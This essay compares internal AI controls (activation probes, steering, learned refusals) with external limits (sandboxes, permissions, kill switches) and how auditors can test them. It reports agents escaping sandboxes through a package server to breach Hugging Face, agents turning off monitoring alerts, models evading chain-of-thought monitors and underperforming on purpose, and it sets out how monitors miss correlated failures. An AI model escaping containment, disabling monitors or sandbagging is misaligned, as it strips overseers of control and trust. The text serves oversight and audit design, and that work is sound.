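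Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with staff on an approved list, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

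These limits can keep an assessor from finding out whether a control was running. Suppose engineers switched off a noisy probe for two weeks in August, and the change history has no entry for it. An assessor with full access to activations would find a working probe in December. The assessor could quickly learn of the gap from an engineer who remembered the complaints, or from a message sent that August. Von Arx makes the general point that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

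OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation. thezvi writes that the stated reason was inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, and that the firings could deter others from talking to assessors. The three regard the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, rather than being hired for a specific job.

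OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It points out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The reply is partly convincing, since a pilot has to start somewhere and a team that has never worked inside a company may learn more from a narrow question than from unlimited access. But it doesn't explain why Altman promised more. thezvi also observes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Wider access alone would not close that gap, because a monitor could do well in every technical test while the company failed to act on its alerts.

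OpenAI also presents the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could satisfy a pledge to assess "safety controls" by reviewing sandboxes, permissions and written procedures, without examining a model's internals.

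### Customers of closed models and users of open weights

Most organisations that depend on a closed model have less access than AL1 provides. They send and receive text, sometimes with token probabilities, and cannot turn the filters off or see the full chain of thought. A bank that builds a customer service agent on such a model can count how often the agent refuses improper requests, but cannot tell whether a probe is monitoring the agent or whether the provider has changed the threshold. Unless providers adopt proofs of computation, the bank has to rely on the provider's published error rates and on outside assessors' reports.

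Government testers cannot always check the safeguards on a released model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute had tested an earlier configuration, so its results could not establish how well the released safeguards worked.

Someone who downloads an open model can do much more, because the weights are on their own machine. They can read any activation, estimate a refusal direction, remove it, install a probe and keep a complete log. This is why outside researchers used open models for most of the experiments on steering and activation control. If the bank ran an open model itself, it could answer all five audit questions about its own system, but its regulator would still have to decide whether to trust the bank's records.

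Open weights come without the serving code, so reviewers can't see which controls another company applies when it hosts the same model. They often also come without the training data that would explain a strange result. Anyone who has the weights can remove a learned refusal with a small edit. An organisation that chooses an open model in order to inspect it takes on the work of installing and testing controls that a closed provider would otherwise supply.

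### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire, and for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The records have to help identify risks and let people monitor how the system operates, and providers normally have to keep the records they control for at least six months. The article does not mention activations, probes or any other internal signal. A hiring tool that logged its inputs, recommendations and times of use could plausibly comply without storing any probe scores, and a company that built such a tool on a closed model would be unable to store them.

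These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues interpret this as at least black-box access, with the chain of thought and the model versions that have the fewest safety measures. They also read the code as treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. In their reading, signatories may provide further access, such as access to activations, to reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities in a test. They acknowledge that others could interpret the code differently.

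The Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it requested are insufficient or if it wants to investigate EU-wide risks, and it can appoint independent experts to do this. It may request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording does not mention activations but seems broad enough to include them. A provider that refuses access can face a fine. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026.

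## Internal controls compared with externally enforced limits

Many of the limits on an AI agent operate outside the model, so a company can meet the EU's logging rules without recording any of the model's internal signals. A database server, for example, logs an agent's attempts to delete data even if nobody understands why the agent made them. The case for auditing internal controls therefore depends partly on what those controls add to external limits.

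### How external limits work

A language model can't delete a file or open a website by itself. It writes a request, such as a command, and ordinary software carries it out. An external limit is a check in this process, where software or a person decides whether the request may go ahead.

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually virtual, that runs the agent's commands. Its operating system controls which files a command may read or change. A log can show each command, the files it touched and any access the system denied.

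Network isolation restricts which other computers the sandbox can reach. A firewall checks the destination of each connection against a list of approved addresses and records the time, the source and destination addresses, the amount of data and whether the connection went through. The data is often encrypted, so the log may show that 40 MB went to an approved address without showing what the data contained.

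Permissions belong to accounts. When an agent logs in to a database, for example, the server allows only the operations listed for the agent's account. Each log entry records the account, the operation and the result. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI has reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when its current task doesn't need them.

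Input and output filters scan the text that enters or leaves the model. A filter that looks for 16-digit card numbers follows an exact rule. A filter for dangerous chemistry has to be a trained classifier, so it has a threshold and error rates like a probe. But a reviewer can read the same text the filter scanned, and the log can store it with the score and the decision.

When human approval is required, the agent pauses before a risky action until a person accepts or rejects it. The log records who decided, what they saw and how long they took. If most approvals take two seconds, probably nobody is reading the requests. Reviewing 400 requests a day at 30 seconds each takes more than three hours, so approval works best for rare actions.

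### Comparing the two families

An external rule such as "this account may not delete tables" is exact. An internal rule such as "raise an alarm when the projection passes 2" is exact too, but it applies to a number, and nobody can list all the requests that push the projection past 2. External rules, however, specify actions regardless of their purpose, so a ban on deleting tables also blocks a cleanup that the owner wanted, and permission to send email covers fraudulent messages as well as honest ones.

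Externally enforced limits are much easier to test than internal controls. If a database has 40 tables and 12 kinds of operation, a script can try all 480 combinations from the model's account in a few seconds, and the result holds for any model that uses that account. If a model trained to refuse does so in all 300 trials, that only puts its failure rate below about 1% on similar prompts.

The 480 tests still don't cover ways around the rule, such as a flaw in the server or a stolen administrator password. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company looks for these by having teams of its strongest models try to escape its sandboxes, reach the live internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. The test is sensible, but its result depends on how hard the models try. GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to evade monitoring, so a failed escape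 attempt by such a model is weaker evidence of a secure sandbox than it seems.

Internal controls and external limits also leave different records. When a database refuses a command, the log shows the refusal, but a case that a probe misses gets a low score, just as ordinary traffic does. External limits can also fail without the log showing it. If an agent obtains an administrator's password and uses it to delete data, the server will record the deletion as authorised.

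External limits need little computing power, but they take engineering work and restrict what researchers can do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research workloads that could run code or use tools with internet access, and assessed each one before letting it resume. Help Net Security reported in August that a significant number were still waiting for more secure environments and that the changes had caused significant costs and delays. A probe needs very little computing power, but the reviewers behind it need much more.

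Someone who steals a model's weights also gets its learned refusal, which they can remove with a small edit. They don't get the probes, steering code, sandbox or permissions, because these are separate from the weights. Protection against theft therefore has to come from restricting access to the weights. OpenAI says it has tightened this access since July.

| Point of comparison | Learned refusal | Probe or steering | External limit |
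|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone write the rule down exactly? | No | Yes, as arithmetic on activations, but its meaning is an estimate | Yes for sandboxes, network rules and permissions; usually not for trained filters or human judgement |
| Can someone test enforcement without understanding the model? | Only by sampling its behaviour | The calculation, but not whether the signal means what its label claims | Yes for the listed operations; unknown ways around the rule remain |
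| What does it cover? | Potentially any request, including one for harmful text | The concepts in its training examples, on the traffic it runs on | Actions that pass through the check, whatever their purpose |
| How does it typically fail? | The model complies with a reworded request | The signal is missing or misleading, or steering is too weak | Misconfiguration, a software flaw or stolen credentials |
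| What does it cost? | Training, and refusals of harmless requests | Little computing for the control itself; more for reviewing alarms | Engineering, delays and lost abilities |
| Does it travel with copied weights? | Yes, but a small edit can remove it | No | No |
| Who can verify it? | Anyone with the weights | Someone with the weights, the control's files and the operating logs | Whoever runs the system, and any assessor they admit |

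The last row matters for customers of closed models. A bank can't inspect its provider's probes, but it can write and test the permissions on its own database. It can't test the sandboxes in which the provider trains the model, so it depends on the provider or an outside assessor for those, as it does for the probes.

### An agent that tries to delete a database

Suppose a company's maintenance agent receives a support ticket with a mistaken request to delete the customer database. The table shows how three versions of the system, each with only one control, handle the request.

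| Only control | What happens | Evidence afterwards | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned refusal | The model replies that it won't delete the database | The reply in the transcript, and no deletion in the database log | Why it refused, and whether it would refuse a reworded ticket |
| Probe | The projection reaches 2.6, above the threshold of 2, and the system alerts a reviewer. The deletion may go ahead in the meantime | The score, threshold and time; the reviewer's response; any deletion in the database log | Whether the probe would catch other dangerous requests |
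| Missing permission | The agent sends the command and the server refuses it | The time, account, command and refusal in the server's log | Why the agent tried, and whether it would look for another way |

Only the missing permission can be tested without the model. The auditor can log in with the agent's account, send the same command to a test copy of the database and see it rejected in the same way. For the learned refusal, an auditor with the weights could replay the ticket, remove the refusal direction and see whether the model then sends the command. This would give evidence about the cause, but it takes much more work and applies to only one ticket.

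The probe's usefulness depends on when its result arrives. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitoring of training is asynchronous, so the agent doesn't wait for the result. Deleting a database may take seconds, and if an alert came 15 minutes later, the company could do little more than restore its backup. A company could make the agent wait for the probe's result before every deletion, but then each false alarm would interrupt legitimate work.

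A system with all three controls is safer but can be harder to audit from its logs. If the model always refuses, it never sends the command, and the server has nothing to block. If the logs show no blocked deletions for a year, the permission may be missing, as intended, or somebody may have granted it by accident and the model has never used it. An auditor therefore has to test each control with the others bypassed.

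Internal evidence becomes more useful if the agent persists. Suppose the server refuses the command at 14:03, the agent finds and uses an administrator's password, and the server logs a successful deletion by the administrator at 14:20. Both log entries are accurate, but neither shows that the agent made the deletion. The transcript might show it, and a probe for unauthorised access might have raised an alarm between the two entries.

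### When containment failed in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping limits that were entirely external. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that many of the sandboxes had no internet access but could reach an internal server that downloaded software packages from the internet for them. The agents found ways to make this server send requests on their behalf. They also used it to exchange messages, although most were supposed to work alone.

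An auditor who tested each connection separately could have found them all working as intended. The dangerous route was visible only when the connections were considered together, so a more useful test would check whether anything inside the sandbox could reach the internet through any number of steps. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that OpenAI has since redrawn its network boundaries so that breaking into one workload isn't enough to reach the internet or internal networks.

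The external systems did leave evidence. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and some internet access that the rules didn't allow. In early July, heavy agent activity took down the package server, but the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations. A security alert about unusual credential use led investigators to the agents on 19 July, 54 days after the first unintended internet access and several days after the breach. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

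The external limits failed to contain the agents, but an alert from an external security system eventually exposed them. This took so long largely because people did not connect or act on the information they had. Probe scores could also have been recorded without anyone understanding them in time.

#### What the replay measured

OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were off during the July evaluation. The company's claim that its expanded system would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach comes from a later replay. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did this reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

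The result covers the whole monitoring system, in which activation probes are only the first stage. A reviewer that read the agents' reasoning and commands could have detected the escape without the probes. To isolate the probes' contribution, OpenAI would have to replay the same activity with and without them and compare the alerts. Neither Diario TI nor Business Today reports such a comparison.

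Hindsight may also have improved the result. OpenAI writes that during its investigation it improved a chain-of-thought monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the expanded system includes those improvements, the replay tested it on a case it had already been adapted to catch. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had never seen.

### The September alert and the stop that came late

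On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot by using a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. An alert followed within 15 minutes. Because it came during a live run, it is better evidence than the replay that the monitoring system can work in practice.

The alert is not good evidence that probes work. Like the July replay, it came from a whole monitoring system, and the account of it comes from OpenAI itself. If the exemption for frontier training that NDTV Profit reported already applied, this run would have gone straight to the AI reviewer, and the probes would have played no part in the alert.

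Stopping the OpenAI run was also harder than detecting the problem. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

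On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. Each job gets an ID from Control Room when it starts.
2. The job sends this ID with every request for output from a model.
3. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks whether Control Room still authorises the job.
4. If a monitor has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request.

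Control Room is a good example of an external limit that an outsider could test. Without knowing anything about the model's activations, an assessor could start a harmless job, order it to stop and time how long the output continued. The output is supposed to stop within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system temporarily stores authorisations to handle the volume of requests.

Researchers write and frequently change the code for their own jobs. OpenAI therefore put the check in the few shared inference engines that all research output passes through, where a mistake in a job's code can't remove it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also searches continuously for engines running without Control Room. This search is necessary because Control Room's orders would have no effect on an engine outside the system.

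Control Room fails closed, so if the service stops working, the engines reject every request until it returns. A fault in Control Room can therefore stop all the research that depends on it. A probe that only raises alarms normally fails open, since the model can keep running without it.

But the 35 seconds starts when Control Room receives the order. In September, almost all the delay came before that, while people decided what to do. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. That would address the September delay more directly, though some false alarms would also cause interruptions.

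### Which kind of control should carry the weight

One answer is to rely mainly on external limits, because people can check them. The comparison above supports this when auditing a particular rule. A permission test gives the same result whatever the model's goals are, and a customer can repeat it after every update. A probe offers no comparable guarantee, because even an honest developer can only estimate how often it misses something.

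OpenAI takes a similar position on training, when it is least certain how a model will behave. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and places them behind three barriers: a sandbox that restricts their privileges, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

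External limits become harder to set once people want the model to do useful work. IT Home reports that OpenAI's employees can give a deployed model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A coding agent needs to change code, so permissions strict enough to block every harmful change would also block the useful ones. An external limit can still restrict how much damage the agent can do, but something else has to judge whether an allowed action is harmful.

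Others argue that external limits will fail against sufficiently capable models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a sandbox restriction, but a newer model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI paused access to this model, then added tests and monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access for a limited group. thezvi compares this kind of repair, patching one problem after another, to "sitting on a time bomb".

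The July incident makes this argument hard to dismiss. Even an accurate list of permitted connections can miss a flaw that a model discovers. If models become able to find such flaws faster than people can repair them, passing a past sandbox test will be weaker evidence each month that the sandbox is secure.

The failure of external limits does not make internal evidence reliable. A model that can defeat those limits may also learn to weaken its activation signals, and current probes miss many attacks even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour. That is a reasonable goal for training, but an auditor would have to rely mostly on a learned tendency that nobody can write down or test exhaustively.

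The third position is to combine layers, so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI adopted this approach explicitly in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and alignment and system-level controls become more important as a model gains broader access. Before moving to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that considers whether all the protections together are sufficient.

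This is the most convincing of the three positions, but it implies that as a model gains access to more systems, the developer relies more on the model's learned behaviour, the layer outsiders find hardest to verify. A review that reports only that the combined protections are sufficient would hide this change. An auditor should ask which layer would prevent each serious harm if the others failed, and what evidence shows that it would.

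External limits are the better foundation wherever the task allows them, because they can enforce a ban on internet access or database deletion without anyone interpreting the model. Internal controls are most useful where the danger lies in the content or purpose of an allowed action, such as sabotage hidden in an ordinary code change. In both cases, the developer needs a reliable way to stop the system when a control raises an alarm.

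### Whether the layers fail independently

Suppose agents make 10,000 harmful attempts. A sandbox stops 99% of them, so 100 get through. A monitor detects 90% of all the attempts. If the sandbox and the monitor fail independently, the monitor misses 10 of the 100 that got through.

Suppose the attempts that get past the sandbox come from the most capable agents, which are also better at evading the monitor. If the monitor misses 60 of these 100 attempts and 940 of the other 9,900, its overall detection rate is still 90%. But 60 harmful attempts now get past both layers, six times as many as if the layers failed independently. A developer who assumed independence could report both success rates accurately and still greatly overstate the combined protection.

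One reason to expect related failures is that a model capable of finding a software flaw may also be better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as relayed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. An activation probe might help because it uses different evidence, but only if the model can't weaken both signals together.

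A monitor built from a similar model may also share the agent's mistakes, and if it finds the agent's excuse convincing, it adds little protection even when it runs on a separate computer. METR used AI systems to help analyse the July transcripts, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed those systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes him as calling the analysis "very credulous".

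Layers can also share infrastructure. During the July incident, agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. That much access might let an agent alter a monitor or its log if they were on the same cluster. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that, separately from this incident, OpenAI agents weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during two coding tasks.

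A management decision can remove several layers at once, without the agent having to defeat any of them. In the July evaluation, OpenAI ran its models with reduced safeguards to measure their capabilities, and its behaviour monitors were also inactive. OpenAI was therefore relying more on the sandbox than it would have in an ordinary deployment. Calculations that assumed the other layers were working normally would not have applied.

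Gaps in coverage can also weaken externally enforced limits. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, METR and Redwood Research estimated that OpenAI's monitoring rules covered only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. If the remaining traffic comes from unusual tools or test environments, the other limits may also be weakest there. OpenAI says it has repaired the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the repairs.

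Developers can make shared failures less likely by giving different teams control of the sandbox and the monitor, running the two on separate infrastructure, and using a reviewer from a different family of models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend keeping agent transcripts in write-once storage, which would prevent an agent from editing them afterwards. Write-once storage doesn't help if the agent can falsify an entry before the system saves it, so the agent must also be unable to tamper with the recording software.

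An auditor can test whether the layers are independent by measuring how the second performs when the first has failed. OpenAI's red-team exercises could provide such cases. If the attacking models escape a test sandbox 60 times, the auditor can replay those runs through the monitor, and through the probes alone, and count how many each detects. If the monitor detects all 60, and the runs are independent and representative, its miss rate on such escapes is probably below about 5%. That figure would be much more useful than a 90% detection rate averaged over attempts the sandbox had already stopped.
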